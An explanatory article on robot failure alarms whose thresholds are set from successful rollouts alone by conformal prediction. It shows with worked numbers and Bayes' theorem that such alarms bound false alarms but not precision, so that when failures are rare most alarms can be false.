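# How rare robot failures affect the precision of alarms calibrated only on successes

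## What an alarm calibrated only on successes promises

A robot failure alarm is software that monitors a robot during a task and signals when the attempt seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or a person can step in. Developers of many recent alarms set the trigger level using successful attempts alone. This lets them limit how often the alarm interrupts a successful attempt, but they can't estimate from it how many failures the alarm will catch. If the robot seldom fails, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the alarm interrupts only a small share of successes.

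Most of these robots run a learned policy, a program that takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions and outputs the next movements. In imitation learning, developers fit the policy to recordings of people guiding the robot through the task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) worked with a simple simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. A rollout is one attempt, from start to success, failure or timeout. Their policy succeeded in about 90% of rollouts. In the rest, the arm never picked up the nut, dropped it on the way, or left it tilted on the peg.

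While a rollout runs, a second program computes a failure score, which is meant to rise when the robot is failing. The score that did best in tests by Xu and colleagues comes from a neural network trained on the robot's observations in successful demonstrations. This score rises as the current observation departs from those in the demonstrations. On the nut task, it jumps at about the moment the gripper loses its hold. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold, which someone has to choose.

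### Why developers use successes

Placing the threshold where it best separates successes from failures takes many examples of both, and failures are slow to collect when the policy is good. In the same simulated test suite, a robot moving a drinks can from one bin to another succeeded 98% of the time, so a thousand rollouts yielded only about 20 failures. On a physical robot folding a towel, 50 rollouts yielded two. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, had to stage every failure on their tissue-retraction task because the policy succeeded in all 20 undisturbed attempts. *SAFE* (2025), which presents an alarm for policies that follow written instructions across many tasks, left out one task because the policy almost never failed at it.

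*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot in a complex environment can fail in more ways than anyone can label. An alarm tuned to drops and missed grasps may do badly on kinds of failure that nobody collected. Successes are easier to collect because a decent policy produces them in normal operation.

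In success-only calibration, the developer sets the alarm threshold using only the scores of successful rollouts. The score itself may still be trained on failures. *SAFE*, for example, trains its score on both successful and failed rollouts but sets the threshold from successes alone.

### Setting the threshold

The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. The simplest version goes like this:

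1. Run the policy until it has completed n successful rollouts that played no part in training the score.
2. From each rollout, keep only the highest value that the failure score reached.
3. Sort these n peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a nominal false-alarm rate α, the upper limit on the chance that a successful rollout triggers an alarm. The threshold is the peak at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

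Huang and colleagues use this method unchanged, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a close variant with α at 10%. Keeping each rollout's peak score matters because a single crossing at any moment is enough to interrupt a success. Römer and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each moment, based only on the scores at that moment. The chance of a false alarm then builds up over the rollout, and their guarantee no longer applies. That version left 65% of successful rollouts without a false alarm, compared with 87% for a single threshold set from the peaks.

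Suppose a developer collects 99 successful nut placements and chooses α = 5%. Since (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, the threshold is the 95th lowest peak, and four of the calibration successes lie above it. Now the robot completes one more success. If this success is exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that it comes from the same conditions and the order of the 100 successes carries no information, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lies above the 95th calibration peak, which puts it in one of the top five places, so the probability of an alarm is 5%.

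For any n, let k be the rank in step 4. The new peak exceeds the threshold in n + 1 − k of its n + 1 possible places. Because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), these make up at most a fraction α of the places. Ties between scores can only lower this fraction.

The "+1" counts the new rollout itself. It makes little difference with hundreds of rollouts but can matter with few. With 20 successes and α = 5%, the recipe sets the threshold at the highest peak. Taking the 95% point of the 20 peaks would set it at the second-highest, and the chance of a false alarm would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction, so it calls its level approximate.

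The formula also sets a minimum number of successes for each limit. A 5% limit needs at least 19. Huang and colleagues used exactly 19 for each task, so their threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. Römer and colleagues had ten successes for each of their two physical tasks, which cannot support a limit below 1 in 11, about 9%, but they averaged their results over nominal rates from 1% to 10%.

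A constant threshold ignores how scores drift during a normal rollout. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect therefore use a threshold that changes over time, called a functional conformal band. The developer splits the successful rollouts into two groups and uses the first to compute the average score at each moment and the normal spread around it. For each rollout in the second group, the developer finds the largest excess over the average, in units of that spread, and ranks these excesses just as the simple recipe ranks peaks. The threshold at each moment is the average plus the resulting multiple of the spread. On the nut task the two groups held 269 and 629 successes, and *ReAP* (2026) uses the same 30/70 split. Each rollout in the second group still contributes one number to the ranking, so the rank argument still applies. Whether the band catches more failures than a constant threshold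 depends on the score. Römer and colleagues detected 72% of failures with a band and 59% with a constant threshold, while Huang and colleagues' best score detected 87.5% with a band and 95.6% with a constant threshold.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Huang and colleagues counted how many failed and successful rollouts did and did not trigger an alarm across four surgical tasks, with a camera on the robot's wrist and α at 5%. They counted an alarm on a failed rollout as correct only if the score was above the threshold at or after the moment the failure began.

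| | Rollout failed | Rollout succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 306 (true alarms) | 2 (false alarms) | 308 |
| No alarm | 14 (misses) | 78 (correct silences) | 92 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The realised false-alarm rate, f, is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm: 2 of 80, or 2.5%. The detection rate, d, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of failed rollouts that trigger one: 306 of 320, or 95.6%. The miss rate is 1 − d, or 4.4%. The base rate, p, also called prevalence, is the share of all rollouts that fail, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms raised on rollouts that would fail: 306 of 308, or 99.4%.

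Both f and d are calculated within a single column of the table, but precision is calculated along a row, so it depends on how many failures and successes the table contains. The researchers chose that mix, staging 230 of the 320 failures. Failures make up four-fifths of the table, and nobody would put a robot that fails that often into service.

### What the limit covers

Success-only calibration limits f, the false-alarm rate in the "succeeded" column. The limit applies per rollout, so at α = 5%, a robot that completes 1,000 successful rollouts should produce no more than about 50 false alarms on average, however long each rollout lasts.

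The 5% in the rank argument is an average over both the calibration rollouts and the new rollout, but a developer calibrates only once. With 19 successes, the threshold is the highest peak, so f exceeds 10% whenever none of the 19 peaks falls in the top tenth of the distribution of peaks from successes. If the rollouts are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 to the power of 19, or 13.5%. About one in seven developers who follow the recipe correctly will therefore get more than double the nominal rate. With 99 successes, the probability falls to about 2.5%.

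Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, observed the same gap between the average and the single case. They calibrated on peaks with a 10% target in 14 runs. On fresh rollouts of familiar tasks, f averaged 9.3%, in line with the target, but only 8 of the 14 runs met it. Some of those misses probably reflect small test sets, since each run held back only a tenth of its familiar-task rollouts for this check.

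The detection rate has no such limit, because successes don't show how high the score climbs when the robot fails. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns recognising successes, not failures. In the surgical experiments, Huang and colleagues ran the same method with a second, fixed camera, again calibrated on 19 successes with α at 5%. It raised no false alarms in 80 successes, a better result than the wrist camera's, but it detected only 46.2% of failures. When the gripper held the needle insecurely, the alarm detected 18 of 20 cases with the wrist camera and none with the fixed camera. Even a score made of random numbers would keep f within its limit, because the rank argument doesn't require the score to be related to failure.

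Precision has no guarantee either. Podolinsky and colleagues note that a method cannot put a lower bound on precision without a guarantee on the detection rate.

Everything so far also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts its guarantee to successful rollouts in familiar conditions. When Xu and colleagues gave their physical robots a crumpled towel with a stray spatula beside it, or a green towel in place of a white or grey one, thresholds calibrated in ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success. The robot still finished some of these tasks, but slowly and with jitter, which raised the scores. On tasks absent from calibration, the false-alarm rate of *SAFE* exceeded α on three of five benchmarks. In the 14 runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, false-alarm rates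 on unfamiliar tasks were 15.6% for a 10% target and 37.2% for a 20% target.

A change in conditions does not always do this much damage. Xu and colleagues found that their simulated thresholds still worked well after the camera was shifted by 10 centimetres, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on successful rollouts looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But these results come from particular robots, so a developer who moves an alarm to new conditions has to measure f again.

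Calibrating on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own successful rollouts is a less visible breach of exchangeability. Demonstrations are successes too, and developers already have them. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's successful rollouts had median peaks 2.2% to 8.4% lower than the demonstrations. A threshold calibrated on demonstrations would therefore tend to be too high for the robot and miss more failures.

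### The "95% confidence" misreading

An alarm calibrated on successes at α = 5% has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This does not mean 95% confidence that the robot is failing when the alarm sounds, though the wording in the literature can suggest it. *SAFE* states the false-positive bound correctly, but the same passage says that a score leaving the band allows one to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. Xu and colleagues describe their α of 0.05 as a "95% confidence interval". This wording is defensible as statistical jargon, since "confidence" there describes how the procedure behaves when nothing is wrong, but a person standing next to a stopped robot will take it to mean confidence that the robot is failing.

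The calibration limits P(alarm | success), the probability that a successful rollout sets off the alarm, but the person at the robot wants to know P(success | alarm), the probability that an alarm is false. This second probability is one minus the precision. Confusing the two is the same error as taking a p-value of 0.05 to mean a 95% chance that an effect is real.

If a policy never fails and its alarm has a realised false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, 1,000 rollouts produce about 50 alarms, all of them false. The calibration guarantee holds, but the precision is zero. In the surgical tests, which had the same nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, four rollouts in five failed and the precision was 99.4%.

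## Finding the failure rate that applies in service

Calibration on successes gives no estimate of the base rate of failure, p, so someone has to run the robot under the conditions it will face in service and count the failures. During this count, the alarm should record when it fires but not stop the robot, because nobody can tell whether a stopped rollout would have failed.

Small changes in conditions can change p substantially. When Xu and colleagues raised a simulated camera by 10 centimetres partway through each rollout, the failure rate rose from 2% to 16% on the drinks-can task and from 23% to 47% on a harder assembly task. Their alarm thresholds still worked well after this shift, so a steady false-alarm rate is not evidence that p has stayed steady.

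### Choosing the unit

Since α is a limit per rollout, p must be the share of rollouts that fail, with a rollout defined as it was during calibration. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a mobile robot that stocks supermarket shelves. In 70 tasks of about ten objects each, the robot handled more than 98% of the objects correctly but completed 61 tasks in full. The base rate p is therefore under 2% if each object counts as a rollout, and about 13% if each task does.

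A developer who mixes these units will also miscalculate the false alarm rate. An alarm calibrated at α = 5% on single objects has ten chances to go off falsely during a ten-object task. If false alarms on different objects are independent, the alarm can interrupt as many as 40% of faultless tasks.

Operators often measure reliability by operating time instead. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a policy for a humanoid robot, uses the mean time between interventions, which is the length of a continuous run divided by the number of times a person had to step in. The paper counts an intervention when the robot exceeds a task's time limit or an operator aborts the attempt. In a one-hour run on a logistics job, the robot averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions and completed 124 tasks.

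A mean of 137.4 seconds between interventions gives about 26 interventions in the hour. If each one ended a single attempt, the robot made about 150 attempts and failed 17% of them. This base rate is consistent with the 82.7% success rate that *Habilis-β* reports. Dividing the average length of an attempt, 24 seconds, by the mean time between interventions gives the same rate.

Estimating p from the time between interventions also requires the number of attempts. In the same test, an older policy, π0.5, averaged 46.1 seconds between interventions, about a third as long. But it was slower and completed only 19 tasks in the hour, so it failed on about 80% of its attempts. Counting interventions also misses failures that nobody has to fix on the spot. Of the nine supermarket tasks that went wrong, eight were partial failures, mostly slightly misplaced items, and only one needed a person.

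### Counting the failures the alarm is meant to catch

A runtime alarm plays no part in some robot failures. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of robot arms that lift packages off a conveyor with suction cups, in test cells resembling those of Amazon's package-handling fleet. Over a million picks with the baseline method, the arm failed to deliver the package 2.23% of the time and picked up more than one package 0.84% of the time. In another 4.49% of cases, the planning software found no pick that the arm could make without a collision.

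The software already detects these infeasible picks before the arm moves, so an alarm that monitors the motion isn't needed for them. Leaving them out gives a base rate of about 3.1%, and including them would give 7.6%, assuming no pick is counted in two categories. An alarm meant only for packages that land outside the conveyor would have an even lower base rate, because many missed packages stay on the belt or fall back onto it and the arm tries again.

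*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) makes a similar distinction for robots that pick items out of totes. Leaving an undamaged item in the tote does little harm, but an item on the floor may get in the way of other robots or need a person to remove it. Failures with such different consequences need separate base rates, which a later section discusses.

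The definition of success needs the same care. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) counts an episode as failed if it never reaches the last phase of the task. Under such a rule, a robot that drops a bowl twice and then places it has succeeded. *Stow* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that packs items into fabric bins and grips every item with a fixed force of 80 newtons, which can damage light boxes. If that robot put a crushed box in the right bin, whether this counted as a failure would depend on what the alarm is for. Whoever counts the failures should decide such cases before looking at the rollouts and use the same definition when choosing the successes for calibration.

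### How much a count can show

A few dozen rollouts give only an imprecise estimate of how often a rare event occurs. On the physical towel-folding task of Xu and colleagues, 2 of 50 rollouts failed. The estimated failure rate is 4%, but the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 0.5% to 13.7%.

If no rollout fails, the estimate is zero, which is hardly credible for a physical robot, and only an upper limit is of any use. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the rollouts are independent. The chance that all n succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

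(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For n = 300, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row.

A run of 300 rollouts without a failure is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.01%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. If n is the number of rollouts, a single failure raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. After one failure in 300 rollouts, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1.6%.

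These formulas assume independent rollouts, but real failures come in clusters. In the supermarket trial, several picks sometimes failed within one task, which the researchers attributed to network delays that held up the camera images. *Habilis-β* adds that in continuous work, small errors build up and starting positions drift, which trials don't capture when someone resets the scene each time. Three hundred rollouts from one afternoon therefore carry less information than the formulas suggest. It helps to spread the rollouts over different days and objects, and to use both ends of the interval in later calculations instead of only the middle.

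### Rates that companies report

Generalist, a robotics company, announced in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on tasks where its previous model, GEN-0, reached 64%. Both figures are the company's own, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes them to it. If they hold in service, the failure rate p fell from 36% to 1% in one generation. An alarm recalibrated for the new model at the same α would have about the same false-alarm rate as before, but 1/36 as many failures to detect. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried don't reach 99% and that some jobs would need a higher success rate.

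The company also showed long runs without intervention, including 86 folded T-shirts, more than 200 serviced robot vacuums and 1,800 packed blocks. If these were random samples, the 3/n rule would put upper limits of about 3.5%, 1.5% and 0.17% on the failure rates. But the company may have chosen its best runs. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of completing any given 200 attempts without a failure, so it would soon produce such a run. Selection is much less likely to explain the block-packing run, because at a 1% failure rate the chance of 1,800 successes in a row is about one in 70 million. The failure rate on that task must therefore have been well below 1% if "without intervention" means that nothing went wrong, but a robot that fumbles a block and picks it up again also needs no intervention.

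The Amazon-type picking figures rest on far more data. A million picks are enough to estimate a 2.23% rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. The intervals Li and colleagues print are narrower than the number of picks alone can justify, but the difference hardly matters here. Their improved method, tested on another million picks, cut missed picks to 1.80%, while multi-picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. Updating the policy can thus change the mix of failures as well as the total, so a count made before the update may no longer apply.

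Many announcements give only a relative improvement. In *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Kahn (2026) reports that the warehouse-robot company Nomagic says it roughly halved the rate at which its robots call for human help in live operations. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* reports potential cuts of 38% in mispicks and 41% in items that end up outside the work area, based on a week-long trial of about 17,000 picks. Readers cannot calculate p from these figures without the rate before or after the change.

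Nomagic's targets are more informative. Its chief executive told Kahn that customers expect 99.9% reliability, and its chief scientist said that automation often stops being economical if a robot needs a person even once an hour. At 150 attempts an hour, the speed of the humanoid above, one intervention an hour is a failure rate of 0.7%.

The company concedes that its learned policies don't reach 99.9% on their own. Older, conventional software catches errors and brings the whole system up to standard. The base rate of failure for an alarm on such a robot depends on what the alarm monitors. The rate counts every policy failure if the alarm monitors the learned policy, but only the failures that the conventional software misses if it monitors the whole system.

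### Why a detector paper's test set gives the wrong rate

Companies report or aim for failure rates from about 0.1% to 3%. Researchers test failure alarms at much higher rates, mostly on purpose. For its real-robot test, *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, which fixes p at 50% whatever the policy's true failure rate. Its simulated tests kept the natural mix, but the policies failed often, on 15% to 46% of rollouts in one suite of long tasks and on 12% to 60% in the eight tasks kept from a second suite. The task left out of the second suite, picking up a can of Coke, was probably the most relevant one there for someone setting up an alarm on a working robot, because the policy failed only 2% of the time.

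Xu and colleagues likewise omitted a simulated lifting task because both of their policies succeeded every time. On the towel-folding task, where the policy failed in 4% of rollouts, they put both failures into a test set of 20, which raised the failure rate to 10%. They disclose this, and their reason is sound, since a test set with no failures can't be used to check whether an alarm detects failures.

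Sometimes a reader has to work out the base rate. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested alarms under clutter, reworded instructions and other changes, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Their results include a trivial method that always guesses failure. This method detects every failure, so d = 1, and its precision is simply the share of rollouts that fail, p. Its F1 score is therefore

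F1 = 2p/(1 + p), which rearranges to p = F1/(2 − F1)

The scores reported for it are 0.5266 and 0.8314 in two simulated tests, and 0.7322 and 0.7654 in two tests on a physical robot. These correspond to failure rates of 36%, 71%, 58% and 62%, respectively. The policy that failed 36% of the time failed much less often in ordinary conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained its alarm using simulated rollouts without added changes, of which 436 succeeded and 16 failed, a failure rate of 3.5%.

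A benchmark doesn't have a fixed base rate of failure either. The two simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, a suite that varies the scenes and instructions of standard tasks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran later versions of the same two policy families on tasks from that suite and found failure rates of 13.7% and 11.4%.

An alarm's published precision depends on the failure rate in its test set. *PREFAIL* (2026) compares its own alarm with several versions of the one by Xu and colleagues. Every version of the Xu alarm detected 100% of the failures, and its precision always equalled its overall accuracy, at 37% to 39% in simulation and 48% to 50% on a physical robot. When an alarm detects every failure, those two numbers can be equal only if it also goes off on every success or on none. If it went off on none, its precision would be 100%, so these alarms must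 have gone off on every rollout, and their precision was simply the test set's failure rate. If the same alarm behaved the same way on a robot that fails 1% of the time, its precision would be 1%.

### What the usual scores hide

Researchers usually sum up an alarm in one number, and the common choices go wrong in different ways when failures are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. It doesn't depend on p or on any threshold. It also equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is useless for a reliable robot. If 1% of rollouts fail, an alarm that goes off on 20% of successes produces about 200 false alarms for every ten failures. That is too many for practical use, and four-fifths of the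 range lies above 20%.

An alarm can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a SAFE-style alarm that ranked failures well. But with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it went off on 26.5% of successes in new tests.

In their study, all 262 failures were timeouts, so every failed episode ran for the full 220 steps. A score that only counted elapsed time therefore reached an AUROC of 1.000. One of the real alarms, which counts the time since the robot's hand last moved appreciably, scored 0.979 on whole episodes but only 0.637 on the early part of each. *SAFE* describes the same problem and avoids it by comparing all rollouts of a task at the same moment. Without such a correction, an AUROC may reflect little more than the fact that failed attempts take longer.

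Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, (d + 1 − f)/2. *Foresight* (2026) calls it robust to class imbalance because it gives failures and successes equal weight, however many there are of each. This is an advantage when comparing alarms across test sets, but a percentage point of false alarms always counts the same as a percentage point of misses, even if the robot has 99 successes for every failure.

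Xu and colleagues also use a "weighted accuracy", defined as βd + (1 − β)(1 − f), where β is the share of rollouts that succeed. They say it represents how well a method matches the true mix of successes and failures. However, its weights are the reverse of those in ordinary accuracy, where the detection rate is weighted by the share of failures. As failures get rarer, β approaches 1 and false alarms have almost no effect on the score.

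The table applies these scores to three made-up alarms over 10,000 rollouts, of which 100 fail. The last column gives the F1 score each alarm would get on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

| Alarm | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Weighted accuracy | F1 | F1 on a 50/50 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: d = 90%, f = 10% | 90 | 990 | 90% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
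| B: d = 81%, f = 1% | 81 | 99 | 90% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| C: always goes off | 100 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Alarm B misses nine more failures than alarm A but raises 891 fewer false alarms. The two have the same balanced accuracy. Weighted accuracy is higher for A than for B, and highest for the alarm that always goes off.

Each of these scores implicitly sets how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. With p at 1%, successes outnumber failures 99 to 1, so giving d and f equal weight treats one missed failure as 99 times as bad as one false alarm. Weighted accuracy squares this ratio, to about 9,800. A miss might be that much worse on some robots, but the ratio should depend on the robot's job rather than how often it fails.

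The table shows that F1 does respond to false alarms when failures are rare, but it mixes the quality of the alarm with the make-up of the test set. Alarm A behaves the same way at both base rates, yet its F1 drops from 0.90 to 0.15 at the lower one. A also scores slightly higher than B on the 50/50 test, although B scores far higher at the lower base rate. A high base rate can also make a useless alarm look good. On one of the two physical-robot tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues, always guessing failure scored 0.73, while the best real alarm scored 0.58, averaged over many thresholds.

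### The case for balanced tests

A test set full of failures is still useful for measuring d and f, because neither depends on the mix of failures and successes. If a robot fails 2% of the time, 60 ordinary rollouts will include about one failure, which is far too few to estimate d. Collecting 30 failures at that rate would take about 1,500 rollouts. An alarm that detects 27 of 30 failures has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 98%, which is wide but usable.

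Anyone who knows d and f can combine them with a base rate from the field to compute the precision in service, as the next section does. This works only if researchers report both rates at a stated threshold. *RAFAIL* (2026) does this for each of its physical tasks, listing true and false positive rates beside balanced accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 90% on its own could belong to alarm A or alarm B, and readers cannot recover d and f from it.

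The failures in the test also have to resemble those in service. If researchers stage failures by pulling the object out of the gripper, but the working robot mostly fails by placing things slightly askew, the measured d may be far too high, even if they balance the test carefully.

When failures are rare, an even split is not the best use of effort either. Successes then far outnumber failures, so a small error in the false-alarm rate f can greatly change the precision estimate, and 30 successes are too few to measure f well. Even if none of them triggers an alarm, f could still be nearly 10% by the 3/n rule. Successes are easy to collect on a robot that nearly always succeeds, so a developer can keep every available failure and add several hundred fresh successes from normal work. If 15 of 300 fresh successes trigger an alarm, the interval for f runs from about 3% to 8%.

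## Working out what share of alarms are real

Once p, d and f are known, counting gives the precision. Take 10,000 rollouts of a robot that fails 1% of the time, with an alarm that goes off on 90% of failures and 5% of successes. The robot fails 100 times, and the alarm goes off on 90 of those failures. It also goes off on 495 of the 9,900 successes. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90, or 15.4%, are real.

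In symbols, the share of all rollouts that fail and trigger an alarm is pd, and the share that succeed and trigger one is (1 − p)f. Therefore

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. All three rates must use the same unit.

Odds make the formula easier to use. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives

real alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × d/f

The odds that an alarm is real are the odds that a rollout fails multiplied by d/f, where d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and f is the share of successes that do. With d = 90% and f = 5%, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 18. If a robot fails 1% of the time, an alarm raises its failure odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, so about 15.4% of alarms are real. With the same d and f, most alarms are false whenever the robot's failure rate is below about 5.3%, which corresponds to odds of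 1 to 18.

The table gives the precision for other base rates and false-alarm rates, with the detection rate fixed at 90%.

| Base rate p | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 84% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 3% | 22% | 36% | 74% | 97% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |

The 36% and 1% rows match the average failure rates that Generalist reports before and after GEN-1. If an alarm kept the same d and f through that upgrade, it would distinguish failures from successes as well as before, but its precision at f = 5% would fall from 91% to 15%. Over 10,000 rollouts, total alarms would drop from 3,560 to 585, while false alarms would rise from 320 to 495 because the better robot has more successes to interrupt.

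An uncertain base rate makes the precision uncertain too. The towel-folding robot's failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13.7%, so an alarm with d = 90% and f = 5% could have a precision anywhere from 8% to 74%. After 300 rollouts without a failure, the upper limit on p is 1%, so the same alarm's precision is at most about 15%. It could be as low as zero, because the robot might never fail.

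Averages over several tasks can also mislead. Suppose a robot spends half its rollouts on a task that it fails 10% of the time and half on one that it fails 0.1% of the time. With d and f as before, 49% of all alarms are real, but the share is 67% on the harder task and 1.8% on the easier one. A person who supervises only the easier task will therefore find that almost all alarms are false.

### The same problem in computer security

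Designers of network intrusion detectors met this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

If a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it produces about two real alarms for every false one, a precision of 66%. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, the precision is 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so the precision is about 2%. Axelsson assumed these frequencies and said future work should measure them.

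He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a detector more than the detection rate does. In the odds formula, raising d from 50% to its maximum of 100% only doubles the ratio of real to false alarms, while cutting f from 5% to 0.5% multiplies it by ten.

Precision is a poor guide to how many failures an alarm misses. The surgical alarm detected 95.6% of failures with one camera and 46.2% with the other. If both versions had a false-alarm rate of 5% on a robot that fails 1% of the time, their precisions would be 16% and 8.5%. Most alarms would be false either way, but the first version would miss about 4 failures in 100 and the second about 54.

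The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compares this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would make between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand real. The anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, were all in the worse-performing group, although Axelsson had results for only one kind. Robot alarms calibrated on successes use the same idea, but their task is easier because robot failures are more common than intrusions. A 1% failure rate, for example, is 500 times the intrusion rate on Axelsson's network.

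Axelsson also recommends comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, instead of with the number of harmless events. For the robot that fails 1% of the time, false alarms on 5% of successes amount to five and a half false alarms for every failure detected.

He also found that when intrusions are rare, a detector's silence, unlike its alarms, is almost always correct, however few intrusions it detects. In the robot example, 9,415 of the 10,000 rollouts trigger no alarm, and 99.9% of these succeed. If the alarm detected no failures at all, 98.9% of the silent rollouts would still succeed. A long record of silent, successful rollouts is therefore weak evidence that the alarm works.

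### What calibration on successes allows

Success-only calibration controls only one of the three numbers in the formula, f. It sets an upper limit on f and, on average, keeps f close to that limit. Podolinsky and colleagues note that when a developer ranks the peak scores of n successes, the average false-alarm rate is within 1/(n+1) of α. This holds as long as n is large enough for a threshold to exist and no scores tie.

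The choice of α therefore largely determines the maximum precision. If f is 5% and p is 1%, even an alarm that detects every failure produces 100 real alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 runs, a precision of 16.8%. A developer can calculate this ceiling before collecting any failures. If it's too low for the job, a better failure score won't raise precision enough unless the developer also lowers α.

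Precision can be as low as zero, because every alarm is false when d is zero. If the score is a random number, the alarm goes off at the same rate on failures and successes, so precision equals the failure rate, 1%.

### A lower bound on precision

To put a floor under precision, a developer has to guarantee a detection rate, which takes examples of failure. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, present one method that uses labelled failures to limit both kinds of error. Podolinsky and colleagues use another, called Learn then Test, to calibrate their alarm, VLA-TuG. Suppose such a method guarantees that f is at most α and d is at least β. Putting these worst cases into the formula gives

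precision ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The bound rises with p, so a cautious low estimate of the failure rate is enough to calculate it.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried this in 14 simulated runs. For each limit α, they report the highest guaranteed detection rate β that the method could certify with 90% confidence in at least half of the runs. The bounds on precision ranged from 58% to 71%. On familiar tasks, the measured precision was above the bound in every certified run. On unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, it was above the bound in 70% to 100% of certified runs.

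The method certified between 7 and 10 of the 14 runs, depending on α, and set no threshold in the others. At α = 10%, the strictest limit tested, it could not certify any useful detection rate in half of the runs. When the method sets no threshold, the developer learns before deployment that the alarm can't support the requested rates.

However, about 58% of the rollouts in the calibration sets were failures. The last column of the table shows the bound for a robot that fails 1% of the time, using the same guaranteed rates.

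| Limit on f (α) | Guaranteed d (β) | Reported bound on precision | Bound at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 58.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 35% | 70.7% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 35% | 65.7% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 45% | 67.4% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 55% | 65.8% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 65% | 64.3% | 1.3% |

In the first row, α and β are equal, so a random alarm could meet the guarantee. The reported bound of 58.1% is the share of failures in the calibration data. The other rows guarantee somewhat more, but on a reliable robot none of them rules out an alarm for which 98% of its alerts are false.

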